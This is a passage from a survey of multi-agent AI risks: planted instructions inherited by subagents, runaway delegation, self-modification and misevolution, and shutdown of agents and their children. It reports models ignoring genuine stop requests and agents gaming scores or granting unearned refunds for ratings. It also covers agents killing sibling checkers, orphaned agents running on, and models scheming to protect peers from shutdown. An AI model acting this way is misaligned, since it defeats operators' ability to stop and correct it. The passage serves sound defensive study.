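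A better memory filter might drop the sentence when the parent creates the patch-writing child, and a log of withdrawals might reach that child after the user's correction. Both defences depend on a person or a program recognizing the sentence. Restricting the child's connection to the package server is more reliable because it doesn't depend on that recognition.

### Other frameworks and other models

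Cai and colleagues compared OpenClaw with two other open-source agent frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero. Child agents in Hermes and Agent Zero only carry out single jobs, whereas OpenClaw also supports child sessions that stay open for conversation.

| Weakness | OpenClaw 3.13 | Hermes | Agent Zero 1.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child receives the parent's whole memory | Yes | No, only a prompt for its role and what the parent includes | No, only a prompt for its role and what the parent includes |
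| Role doesn't limit the child's tools | Yes | Yes, though harder to exploit; some commands need the user's confirmation | Yes, though harder to exploit |
| Corrections don't reach a running child | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The better results for Hermes and Agent Zero are attributed mostly to missing features. Both limit memory inheritance by convention, but no rule enforces the limit, so a later version that adds long-lived child sessions could bring the weakness back.

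Cai and colleagues also repeated the OpenClaw attacks with models from five more vendors: MiniMax M2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. The weaknesses appeared with all five. They conclude that the framework is the cause and that changing the model brings "no meaningful security improvement". Their claim about the cause is convincing, since the runtime copies the memory and hands out the tools whichever model it is running. But the paper gives no success rates, so it doesn't establish that changing the model wouldn't help. A model that follows planted text one time in 100 would be a real improvement on one that follows it half the time.

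### Agents that only delegate

Creating agents can also go wrong without an attacker. An agent may give its whole task to a child with the same prompt, which gives it to another child, and so on, without any of them doing the work. Ehrlich and Blackman (2026), in *LCM*, describe this hazard and a rule against it, which they built into a coding agent called Volt. (LCM stands for Lossless Context Management, their method of handling an agent's memory.)

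The scope-reduction rule requires a subagent to declare, before it creates another, which part of the work it will hand over and which part it will do itself. If it can't name a part it will keep, the runtime rejects the request and instructs it to do the work directly. The rule doesn't apply to the root agent, to read-only agents that can't create others, or to an agent that splits its work into parallel jobs.

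The usual alternative to the scope-reduction rule is a depth limit, where the runtime won't create agents below a fixed level. Suppose the parent in the payment example hands the entire repair to a child, which tries to hand it on unchanged. With a limit of five levels, the task can pass through four agents that do no work before it reaches one that has to do it. The scope-reduction rule blocks the second handover, so the first child has to start work. The five-level limit would also block a useful chain of six specialists, which the scope-reduction rule would allow.

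Ehrlich and Blackman argue that no depth limit is necessary, because each handover makes the task smaller and the chain must therefore end. This is true only if there is a smallest possible task. Otherwise, each agent could keep half of the work it receives and delegate the rest, and the chain would never end. The model also writes the declaration, so an agent could keep "checking the result" and hand over everything else, and its child could do the same.

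Agents could also get around the rule through the exemption for parallel jobs, since an agent doing one of those jobs can start parallel jobs of its own. Ehrlich and Blackman saw no runaway delegation when they evaluated Claude Opus 4.6 on questions about long texts. Those questions mostly involve collecting information from many passages, so they may not have tested long chains of handovers much. A counter outside the model is cruder than the rule but doesn't depend on what the model declares, and a runtime can easily use both.

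*Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a loop that neither rule would have stopped. The researchers deliberately attacked agents that had access to email, a chat server and a file system. Someone who didn't own the agents told two of them to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They were still exchanging messages at least nine days later, though they had used only about 60,000 tokens, fewer than 7,000 a day. Neither agent had created the other or given it a task to pass on, so this was an endless conversation rather than runaway delegation.

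In another attempt from the same case study, an agent asked to monitor a file started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. A limit on child agents wouldn't count those scripts, and they would keep running after the agent had ended. In a third attempt, an agent mistook its own earlier messages for those of a copy of itself, perhaps one "forked from identical workspace state", and began posting its source code publicly to compare. It realized its mistake after about six minutes. An agent that can't tell whether it has a copy is unlikely to manage one well, which is a reason for the runtime to keep the record of which agent created which.

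### What current products allow

Coding agents widely supported subagents by March 2026 (Willison, 2026), but their rules for subagents differ and change quickly. The table draws on OpenAI's *Subagents*, Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, an earlier version of that Anthropic page and the OpenClaw documentation.

| Product and date of documentation | Can a child create children? | Default limits on number | What passes to the child |
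|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, May 2026 | Not by default; the user can raise the depth limit of 1 | 6 agent threads open at once | Sandbox policy and permission changes made during the session; model, tool servers and skills unless its definition sets them |
| Claude Code, May 2026 | No | None stated | All tools, for the general-purpose child |
| Claude Code, autumn 2026 | Yes, down to a depth limit | Optional cap on a child's turns | Most tools, unless its definition lists fewer; the parent's permission rules, for built-in children |
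| OpenClaw, September 2026 | Yes, down to level 5 | 5 active children per agent; 8 agents running at once | The requester's tool policy, the sandbox, and shared credentials as a fallback |

Two of these products now let subagents create their own subagents. In May 2026, Anthropic still barred this to prevent infinite nesting, but its later documentation allows it. The OpenClaw version that Cai and colleagues tested did not give child agents the tool for creating agents, but the September default allows five levels. This makes their result about inherited memory more serious for any version that still copies the whole conversation, because a planted sentence can now spread beyond the main agent's own children.

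In September 2026, Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for developers, apparently allowed three levels of subagents and 20 subagents at once by default, with no cap on spending. These figures come from Kelly's *Subagent Permissions Are Inherited by Default*, on another software vendor's blog, so they need checking against the version in use.

A depth limit only loosely controls the total number of agents. Five children per agent and five levels would allow 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 descendants. OpenClaw runs at most eight at a time, but the limit of five counts only active children, so an agent can create a sixth when one ends. OpenAI similarly warns that raising the depth limit in Codex can turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of delegation, and that the cap on open threads doesn't remove the cost. An example configuration in OpenAI's June 2026 documentation still shows a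 depth of one and six threads.

In May, Codex created subagents only when the user explicitly asked for them. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a "proactive" mode, added by June, in which Codex can also create them when it judges that delegation would help. The limits on depth and threads still apply, but the proactive mode lacks one protection of the older mode, in which instructions stored in the project's files can't authorize a subagent. That rule probably blocks some planted requests too.

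Child agents mostly inherit their parent's permissions unless somebody restricts them. If a Codex user loosens permissions during a session, children created afterwards get the looser settings even when their saved definitions have different defaults. Claude Code removes some tools from its subagents, including the one for asking the user a question, but a subagent running in the background can keep the tools for running shell commands, editing files and fetching web pages, along with every tool from outside servers.

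Small configuration mistakes can widen a child's access. According to Anthropic, Claude Code ignores field names it doesn't recognize and reports no error. If a developer misspells the name of the field that restricts a child's tools, the child gets every tool available to subagents, just as it would if the field were missing. Anthropic also says that in the Agent SDK, Claude can start a built-in general-purpose subagent even if the developer has defined none. In Claude Code, a user who wants no subagents has to deny the tool that creates them.

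### Flaws in the runtime itself

All of these limits depend on the runtime's own code. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines that code for agents that run on a user's computer. The paper describes a series of components that build the prompt, interpret the model's reply, load skills, write to memory and check permissions. Each component runs with the full privileges of the user who started the agent, so no internal boundary contains a fault in any of them. For example, a bug in the component that loads skills could give a child agent access to files that the permission check would have refused.

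This describes how such programs are built, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure it, and it doesn't fit every design. Ke's system, described in the first section, runs each agent as a separate Unix process, and Anthropic's hosted platform keeps credentials outside the sandbox where code executes. In both cases, something other than the agent's runtime enforces part of the separation.

The audit's measurements cover only OpenClaw. Zhang and colleagues collected 446 security advisories, published between January and May 2026, for which they could recover the faulty code. The largest class, with 77 cases, was authorization bypass, where the program lets someone do what its permission checks should have prevented. The categories don't separate out faults in creating agents, so the count can't be used to estimate how often a child agent exceeds its limits.

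Zhang and colleagues also wrote rules for finding such faults automatically and tried them on 217 advisories that they had set aside. With one analysis tool, the rules flagged a file involved in 67% of the cases, against 22% for the tool's standard rules. With the other, the figures were 75% and 14%. But on OpenClaw's current code the two sets of rules produced more than 7,000 warnings, and only 6 of the 50 that the researchers checked by hand were correct. Anyone who wants to know whether the permission checks on a child agent work will still have to read a lot of code.

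## What goes wrong when agents rewrite themselves or each other?

Creating a child agent is visible because the runtime has to start something new. But an agent can change itself without starting anything, for example by adding a line to a file it already has permission to write. How much this matters depends on how long the change lasts and how likely anybody is to notice it.

| What changes | How long the change lasts | How someone could notice it |
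|---|---|---|
| A memory note | Until someone deletes it or the runtime stops loading it | By reading it, though an agent may have hundreds |
| An instruction file | In every session until someone edits it back | By comparing the old and new text |
| An installed tool | For as long as it stays in the tool library | By reviewing its code, though a harmful part may stay inactive during tests |
| The agent's own code | In that agent and in every later version built from it | By comparing versions, though the effects are hard to predict |
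| The model's weights | Until someone restores the old weights | Only by testing how the model behaves |

The order is rough. A memory note is the easiest change to read, but people probably read it least. In the payment example, the note that failures in the payment tests are safe to ignore might be one line among hundreds, and it could remain after several careful reviews of the agent's code.

### Safety lost during self-improvement

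Agents can become less safe through changes like these even when nobody attacks them. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They tested four ways agents improve themselves: storing memories, collecting tools, retraining the model, and rearranging the workflow (the sequence of model calls that produces an answer).

To test the memory route, the researchers used a coding agent that summarizes useful strategies from its past attempts. The agent practised for three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that people have confirmed are fixable. The researchers then put the summaries in its context and asked it to write harmful programs. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and it produced harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%. The strategies came from fixing bugs, so a reviewer checking them for dangerous content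 would not have expected this.

For the workflow route, a search program tried 20 rounds of changes to find the sequence of calls that solved the most programming exercises. The winning workflow made three independent attempts at each exercise and combined them in a final step. On a harmful request, that final step could choose the most complete answer, which was also the most dangerous.

The table shows the losses on each route and the results of a simple fix for each. For memory, the fix was an instruction to treat past experience as reference material, not as rules. The workflow and imported tools got similar reminders about safety, and the retrained model got a short round of extra safety training.

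| Route | Measure (higher is safer) | Before | After | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refuses to write harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Refuses to write harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Model weights | Responds safely to harmful requests | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Imported tools | Refuses a software project with malicious code hidden in it | No comparison | 7.28% | 69.0% |

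The figures for imported tools are for the best of six models. The researchers made the 371 test projects by hiding malicious code in eight popular ones.

Agents also misused tools that they had built themselves. In each of 25 cases, an agent first did a harmless task for which it might build a tool, such as unpacking an archive file. It then got a similar task with a security risk, such as an archive made to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely in 65.5% of cases. The tool itself was faulty in 34.5% of cases. In the other 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a check that the new task needed. (The section on permission rules deals with programs that an agent adds while its authority stays the same.)

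Shao, Ren and colleagues found that retraining on self-generated data made every model they tested less safe. One model set itself coding problems and learned from solving them. It gradually became less safe over 200 training steps, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Another agent, which operates a computer by clicking and typing, stopped avoiding phishing sites after it retrained itself.

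Memory can also make an agent less safe suddenly. In a simulation of a customer service agent, the researchers asked the agent ten test questions after every ten rounds of conversation. Its answers stayed about equally safe until round 60 and then became much less safe. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

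In a larger test with 40 hand-written sets of past experiences, seven leading models gave unsafe answers in 71.8% of cases on average when they had these memories and in none when they didn't. One model, acting as a medical agent, told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Because the researchers wrote the memories themselves, the test shows how agents respond to a misleading history but not how often they would acquire one.

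### The same tests on newer models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a February report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, repeats the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models and finds that the problem persists. In the customer service cases, ten of the 11 models gave unsafe answers 90% to 100% of the time with the misleading memories, and at most 10% of the time without them. Several of the same researchers worked on both studies, so this isn't an independent replication.

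The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its "thinking" mode, which gave no unsafe answers in any of the four areas tested. A runtime may copy memory to a child agent regardless of the model, but the response to a misleading memory evidently depends on the model, at least in these cases. The sample is small, with 40 cases across four areas, or about ten per area.

Reminders about safety helped with some failures but not others. Without a reminder, the models accepted between 82% and 95% of the malicious software projects. A reminder cut this from 95% to 2.7% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 86% to 3.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Seed-OSS-36B stayed at 89%. Reminders were less useful for tools that the agents had built themselves, where Claude's rate stayed at 40% and Kimi K2's rose from 40% to 52%. In the customer service cases, GPT-5.2 still gave unsafe answers every time after a reminder not to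 rely on its memories.

### Agents that edited themselves on a forum

The same report also contains a contrary result. Moltbook is a discussion forum whose users are AI agents, mostly built with OpenClaw. An OpenClaw agent keeps its core instructions in a text file called SOUL, which it can edit. Liu, Yu and colleagues let agents use the forum for 48 hours and then examined what changes the agents had made to themselves.

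The researchers used four models: MiniMax-M2.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B-Thinking and the smaller Qwen3-32B. They wrote three starting versions of the SOUL file. The low-safety version told the agent to trust others unconditionally, the medium-safety version called for limited checking, and the high-safety version put security first and made checking mandatory.

The agents stored what they picked up on the forum in six places: their current context, new text files, logs, Python code, the SOUL file, and the files that describe their skills. Someone who monitored only the SOUL file would miss much of the change. The researchers compared three other agent frameworks, which used fewer kinds of storage.

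The number of lines an agent changed in its SOUL file depended on the model and on the starting instructions. MiniMax-M2.1 was particularly active, while the weaker models read posts without changing their own files. Agents with the high-safety file mostly left it alone, but agents with the low-safety file behaved much like those with the medium one. It apparently takes strong instructions to discourage editing, and the agent can change those too, because they are in the same file.

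To measure vulnerability, the researchers built 30 web pages containing planted instructions. Twelve imitated pages from the agents' own platform, and 18 imitated outside sites such as banks and news outlets. They counted how many of the 30 attacks succeeded before and after the change to the SOUL file.

| Model | Successful attacks with the original file | With the edited file |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 of 30 (3.3%) | 0 of 30 (0%) |
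| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 11 of 30 (36.7%) | 10 of 30 (33.3%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 of 30 (23.3%) | 4 of 30 (13.3%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 30 (53.3%) | 10 of 30 (33.3%) |

All four models became less vulnerable, though for two of them the difference was a single attack. Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude at one point that self-modification "preserves rather than degrades safety". That is too strong, because all four models used the same edited file, which MiniMax-M2.1 wrote starting from the medium version. The experiment therefore tested one agent's edits on four models, not four agents that had each edited themselves.

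The agents probably improved because of what they read. Of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook, 34 discussed safety awareness and 12 discussed attacks, with some overlap. In random samples, about a quarter of the posts covered either topic. The researchers suspect that people had interfered with the forum's content. An agent that spends two days reading warnings about planted instructions might well add a warning to its own file, but it might remove one if the forum were full of praise for fast, unquestioning service.

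### How one agent changes another

The Moltbook test also shows that an edit can be carried from one agent to another, since three of the models ran with a file that a fourth had written. The researchers copied that file themselves. In ordinary use, an agent could change another agent in several ways:

- **Editing its files.** The patch-writing child in the payment example could do this to the checking child.
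- **Writing to shared memory.** If several agents load the same project notes, a mistake by one of them becomes part of the others' input in their next sessions.
- **Adding to a shared tool library.** In the tool test above, the runtime offered the agent the three stored tools whose descriptions best matched its task. In a library that several agents use, a faulty tool with a good description would spread in the same way.
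- **Persuading it to edit itself.** An agent posts a message, and another agent reads it and changes its own instructions.

Restricting file access stops the first of these and can limit the next two. It doesn't stop one agent from persuading another to make an edit. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, because the agent that makes the edit is using its own permission on its own file.

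A runtime can close this route by making an agent's core instructions read-only for the agent itself, so that a person or a separate program has to approve each edit. This doesn't protect the other five places where the Moltbook agents stored what they had picked up. Memory is especially hard to lock, because an agent that can't write notes loses most of the benefit of memory. Recording what an agent had read before it wrote each note would help, because an investigator who found a bad forum post could then also find the notes that came from it.

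Flaws in the runtime, such as the authorization bypasses described in OpenClaw's security advisories, can also let an agent change another agent without permission. A faulty check on who may write to a file exposes every agent that loads that file.

### Self-editing as a search: the Darwin Gödel Machine

Self-modification can make agents much better at their work, which is a reason not to simply forbid it despite the many ways it can go wrong. The best-known demonstration is *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Its name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial (see the section on successors for theories of this kind). Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* replaced the proof with a test.

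The system starts with an archive containing one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be picked, and those that already have many working children are less likely. Every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
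3. The parent adds that feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it does well enough, it gets a larger set.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

An agent can join the archive with a lower score than its parent. This can preserve a useful feature that works badly at first, which a system that kept only the best agent would discard. In one run, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents.

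After 80 rounds, the success rate had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The model's weights never changed, and the gains came from better tools and workflows, such as replacing specific text in a file instead of rewriting the whole file. The gains also carried over to another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks with the original agent's code and 59.5% with the evolved code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also report that some variants improved their score without doing the task any better.

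The evolved agents also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best one, which closely resembles the workflow that produced more harmful code in the misevolution tests. This similarity doesn't mean the evolved agents were dangerous, and the researchers found no sign of malicious behaviour in them. But the system selected agents for their coding scores, so a loss of caution would not have counted against them.

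### What the 2026 successors added

The Darwin Gödel Machine's scores are now mainly of historical interest because its successors start from stronger models and search differently. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, lists several of these successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates a possible parent by how well all its descendants have performed, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task.

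*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents better evidence for each edit. Earlier systems showed the agent one failed task and asked it to fix itself. This system can also show the agent two of its own attempts at different tasks, or its own attempt at a task next to one by an agent from another lineage. The second comparison lets an agent copy another's good habits without copying its code.

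A simple model in the paper explains why comparison helps. Suppose that a task fails because one of the agent's parts is broken. The chance of a successful repair is then

p = s × P(the part chosen for editing is broken),

where s is the chance of fixing a broken part once the editor has found it. If the failed task uses ten parts, one of them is broken and s is 0.8, then p is 0.8 × 1/10, or 8%. A second failed task with the same cause might share only three parts with the first. The broken part must be one of those three, so p rises to 0.8 × 1/3, or about 27%. In this model, a wrong guess can also damage a part that was working.

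The experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, and gave the new system and the Huxley-Gödel Machine equal budgets.

| Test | Original agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot (60 tasks) | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro, after evolving on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
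| SWE-bench Multilingual, after evolving on Polyglot | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The third row illustrates the risk of selecting agents with a single test. The agent that the Huxley-Gödel Machine evolved gained 27 points on Polyglot but did slightly worse than the original on harder tasks of a different kind. That drop is small and may be noise, but there was clearly no gain comparable to the one on Polyglot. Liu, Liu and colleagues ran few repeats and acknowledge that they did no dedicated safety audit of the evolved agents. They also note that a bad self-edit can persist in all of the edited agent's descendants.

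In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns test results into instructions for the next edit, and the agents can't change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that procedure part of the code that an agent may rewrite, so agents can get better at improving themselves, including on work other than coding. On a test of predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, the score rose from 0 to 0.71. The original agent scored 0 only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of that gain is trivial.

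To test the idea better, the researchers checked whether the rewritten editing procedure worked on a new task. They used agents that had evolved on paper reviewing and robotics to develop agents for marking solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds, the evolved agents produced a marker that scored 0.63, while the original agent usually made no progress. Transferring only the editing procedure gave almost the same result (0.62), so the procedure accounted for nearly all of the benefit.

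In their main experiments, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept the rule for choosing parents and the procedure for scoring agents out of the agents' reach. They also hid the final test tasks. They note that agents could still game the scores used during training.

### Self-modification or weak tests?

In most of the losses above, the measure used to select changes left safety out. The workflow search counted solved exercises. The customer service agent worked from customer ratings, and customers give good ratings when they get refunds they aren't owed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues themselves warn that a benchmark that omits safety could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next.

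Where a test did measure the relevant quality, the system could recover from a bad edit. In one of the hyperagent runs, an edit left the paper reviewer accepting 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%, from 61% two generations earlier. The agent recorded the mistake in its notes and tried to correct it in its next edit. A safety score could in principle help a system recover from unsafe edits in the same way. The Moltbook result also suggests that self-modification does not inherently make agents less safe, since the agents' edits there reduced the number of successful attacks.

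So weak tests seem to be the main cause, but building better ones is harder than it sounds, partly because safety can decline in steps too small to detect. Suppose each edit lowers an agent's refusal rate by one percentage point, and the runtime tests every new version with 100 harmful requests. Chance can easily move the result by three or four points, so each edit looks harmless compared with the previous version. After 20 edits, a refusal rate that started at 95% has fallen to 75%. Comparing each version with the original instead of its parent would reveal the decline. The gradual loss of safety during self-training suggests that this problem is real.

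Tests can also cover only the situations someone has thought of. Almost half of the unsafe results with self-built tools involved a tool that had no flaw but became dangerous when the agent used it on a different job. Even a perfect inspection of the tool would have missed these cases.

Testing changes is also slow. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks to produce and test 80 new agents. That may be acceptable for changes to code or weights, which happen rarely and affect everything the agent does afterwards. An agent that writes a memory note every few minutes can't wait hours to test each one. For memory, limiting the damage a bad note can do is more practical. If the runtime requires a person to approve every refund above a small amount, an agent with a memory note that refunds earn good ratings can't give away much.

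## What goes wrong when an agent is shut down, or shuts another down?

An operator who finds a planted instruction in an agent's memory can deactivate the agent, but deactivation can stop too much or too little. Someone may stop an agent that should have kept working, such as the one that checks the others. Or the runtime may stop the right agent but leave its child agents running or its production key active.

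### Who may stop whom

Cai and colleagues give a default rule for when agent *a* may terminate agent *b*:

Terminate(a, b) ⇒ kill ∈ κ(a) ∧ ((a, b) ∈ E ∨ a = a₀)

Here κ(a) is the set of capabilities that *a* holds, E is the set of parent-child pairs, and a₀ is the main agent at the root of the tree. So *a* needs the "kill" capability and must be either the direct parent of *b* or the root. An explicit authorization can override the default.

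In the payment example, the parent is the root and may stop any agent. The checking child may stop a test runner that it created, but not its sibling, the patch-writing child. The paper gives the rule both as a formula and in words, and the wording is looser because it lets a parent stop any of its descendants. Neither version lets an agent stop its sibling. If the test runner starts a log reader, the checking child can stop the log reader under the looser wording but not under the formula. The looser version seems more practical, because the test runner may have hung and be unable to stop the log reader itself.

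OpenClaw 3.13 let one child agent terminate another without their parent's approval. The researchers had the main agent create two children, one to report the price of Bitcoin every 30 minutes and one to update the price every ten seconds for an hour. They then told the first child, in an ordinary message, to terminate the second, and it found its sibling and stopped it. The test doesn't apply to Hermes and Agent Zero, whose children only do single jobs.

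The researchers typed the instruction themselves, but they argue that a planted sentence inherited from the parent could have the same effect, and that the target could be an agent doing safety checks. They expect users to notice the attack because a working agent suddenly stops. This is true of a price feed, but less so of a checking agent that reports only problems, because users could take its silence to mean it found none.

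The damage from stopping a child agent that checks patches depends on what the runtime does when it gets no verdict. If the runtime deploys a patch only after the child has passed it, stopping the child just delays the repair, but if it deploys unless the child objects, a faulty patch goes live. Cai and colleagues add that a compromised agent with too many tools could take over the job of the sibling it stopped, so the runtime should also confirm which agent issued a pass.

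Their remedy lets an agent shut down only its own children, meaning the agents it created. To stop a sibling, it needs confirmation from their shared parent. That confirmation is weak protection against planted text, because the child may have inherited the text from the same parent. An agent with command-line access may not even need the runtime's permission, because Unix lets an ordinary process stop others that belong to the same user. An agent that checks other agents would be safer under a separate user account, with a rule that only a person can stop it early.

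### Stop requests, genuine and fake

An operator can also send an agent a message asking it to stop. This lets the agent finish tidily, but it has to judge whether the message is genuine. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measured both possible mistakes, obeying a fake request and ignoring a genuine one. The researchers cut off recorded coding sessions partway, inserted a request to stop, and recorded how a model responded. They tested seven models with six wordings of the request at ten positions in each of 150 sessions, for 63,000 trials. In these trials, the model could ask to have the request's digital signature checked.

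The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (a set of command-line tasks) and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The researchers also ran trials without the signature check. In some of those, they planted a fake stop request in a file or query result, and the right response was to keep working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

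| Model | Didn't comply with a genuine request, signature check available | Didn't comply with a genuine request, no check | Obeyed a fake request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
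| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

When the models had no way to check who sent a request, those that complied most often with genuine requests were mostly the ones most easily fooled by fake ones. The fake requests all used the same wording, and 20 of the 32 were in code files, so the last column is only a rough guide.

In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the failures to comply came after a signature check had confirmed that the request to stop was valid. In some responses, the agent put the task first or said it was nearly finished. When one order to stop mentioned a token budget, Kimi K3 treated the order as a reason to hurry. About half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no reason, and a stated reason may not be the real cause.

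A runtime can stop an agent without its agreement by no longer calling the model. It could ask the agent to shut down, give it a minute to tidy up, and then stop it whether or not it has complied. The figures therefore indicate how often an operator would need to force the shutdown. They don't cover an agent that influences whether its operator asks it to shut down in the first place, and Biyani and colleagues note that such an agent could score as fully compliant.

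Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. The average was about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for the developer sessions, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. The developer sessions are therefore probably the better guide to everyday behaviour. (The section on successors covers theories about why an agent might resist shutdown.)

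### Children that outlive their parent

Stopping an agent may not stop the agents it created. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes subagents that keep running unseen after someone terminates their supervisor. The report attributes this to gaps in how an organization tracks its agents' identities and lifecycles.

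The termination rule makes an orphaned agent harder to stop, because once its parent has gone, the root is the only agent with default authority to do so. If that parent was the root, no agent has that authority. Unix gives orphaned processes a new parent, usually the first process on the machine, and an agent runtime could do the same.

Reid and colleagues' main remedy is recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator (an agent that directs others) signals its subagents to stop when it stops. But an orchestrator that has crashed, or that is following a planted instruction, may never send the signal. The runtime can do the job more reliably from its own record of which agent created which:

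1. Block the creation of new agents anywhere in the subtree.
2. Revoke the subtree's credentials.
3. Stop every agent in the subtree.
4. Check the record for agents that are still running.

Without the first step, an agent could start another child after the runtime had listed the agents to stop.

Reid and colleagues also recommend time limits on agents and caps on their number, their resource use and their rate of calls to outside services. With a 30-minute limit, an orphan that can't extend its own limit can run for at most 30 minutes. Its children need to expire no later than it does. Otherwise, a child created in minute 29 can run until minute 59 and create another child before then, and this can continue indefinitely.

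### Keys that outlive their agent

Suppose the runtime gives the patch-writing child a 60-minute key to production at 2:00 and retires the child at 2:05. Unless someone revokes the key, anyone who has a copy can use it until 3:00, 55 minutes after the child was retired.

If the key lasts L minutes, the agent retires after t minutes, and revocation takes effect r minutes after that, the key still works after retirement for L − t or r minutes, whichever is smaller.

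| Key lifetime | Revocation at retirement | Usable time left after 5 minutes of work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | None | 55 minutes |
| 60 minutes | Takes effect in 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 10 minutes | None | 5 minutes |
| No expiry | None | Until someone revokes the key |

Revoking a key works only if the revocation reaches the service that accepts the key. Some services check a key's signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer, so they keep accepting a revoked key until it expires. Short lifetimes matter most for these services, but they require more frequent renewal. An hour of work takes six 10-minute keys.

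Each agent also needs its own key. If the patch-writing and checking child agents share a key, revoking it to cut off the first also cuts off the second. Reid and colleagues advise against shared credentials and recommend that a revocation mid-task interrupt the agents working on that task. A runtime that checks permissions only at the start of a task would miss a revocation made five minutes later.

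### One agent or the whole subtree

If an agent has merely hung, stopping it alone is usually enough. Its parent can take over its children, and their work continues. If the agent has been following a planted instruction, its descendants may have copied that instruction, so stopping the whole subtree is safer. (The section on permission rules describes a scheme that retires whole subtrees.)

Stopping a subtree also stops legitimate work. Suppose the patch changes how the service records payments, and an agent is installing it on eight servers. If the runtime stops the agent after the third server, three servers record payments in the new format and five in the old one, which may be worse than having either version everywhere. Anything the agents had worked out but not saved is also lost, and a replacement agent may repeat a completed step, such as issuing a refund.

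Reid and colleagues recommend regular checkpoints, so that an operator can return to the last known good state. They also want human reviewers to be able to pause a workflow, revoke access to tools and reverse actions that haven't yet taken effect. Restoring a checkpoint can recover the servers' files, but it can't undo a sent email or a card payment.

Pausing the subtree first lets the operator either resume the installation or reverse it, provided that the runtime suspends the subtree's keys at the same time. The servers will still be in a mixed state for a while, so the installation should be safe to interrupt, for instance by preparing all eight servers before switching any over.

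### Do models protect one another from shutdown?

Some systems use one agent to assess another, and a poor assessment may lead to the second agent's shutdown. In 2026, researchers tested whether models would assess other models faithfully. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* distinguishes between a model protecting itself and a model protecting another model, which researchers call peer preservation.

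The best-known experiments come from a team at the University of California led by Dawn Song. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the team tested seven models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Each worked for a fictional company, where it evaluated another model or managed that model's files. If the tested model did its job faithfully, the other model would be shut down. The prompt contained no instruction to prevent this.

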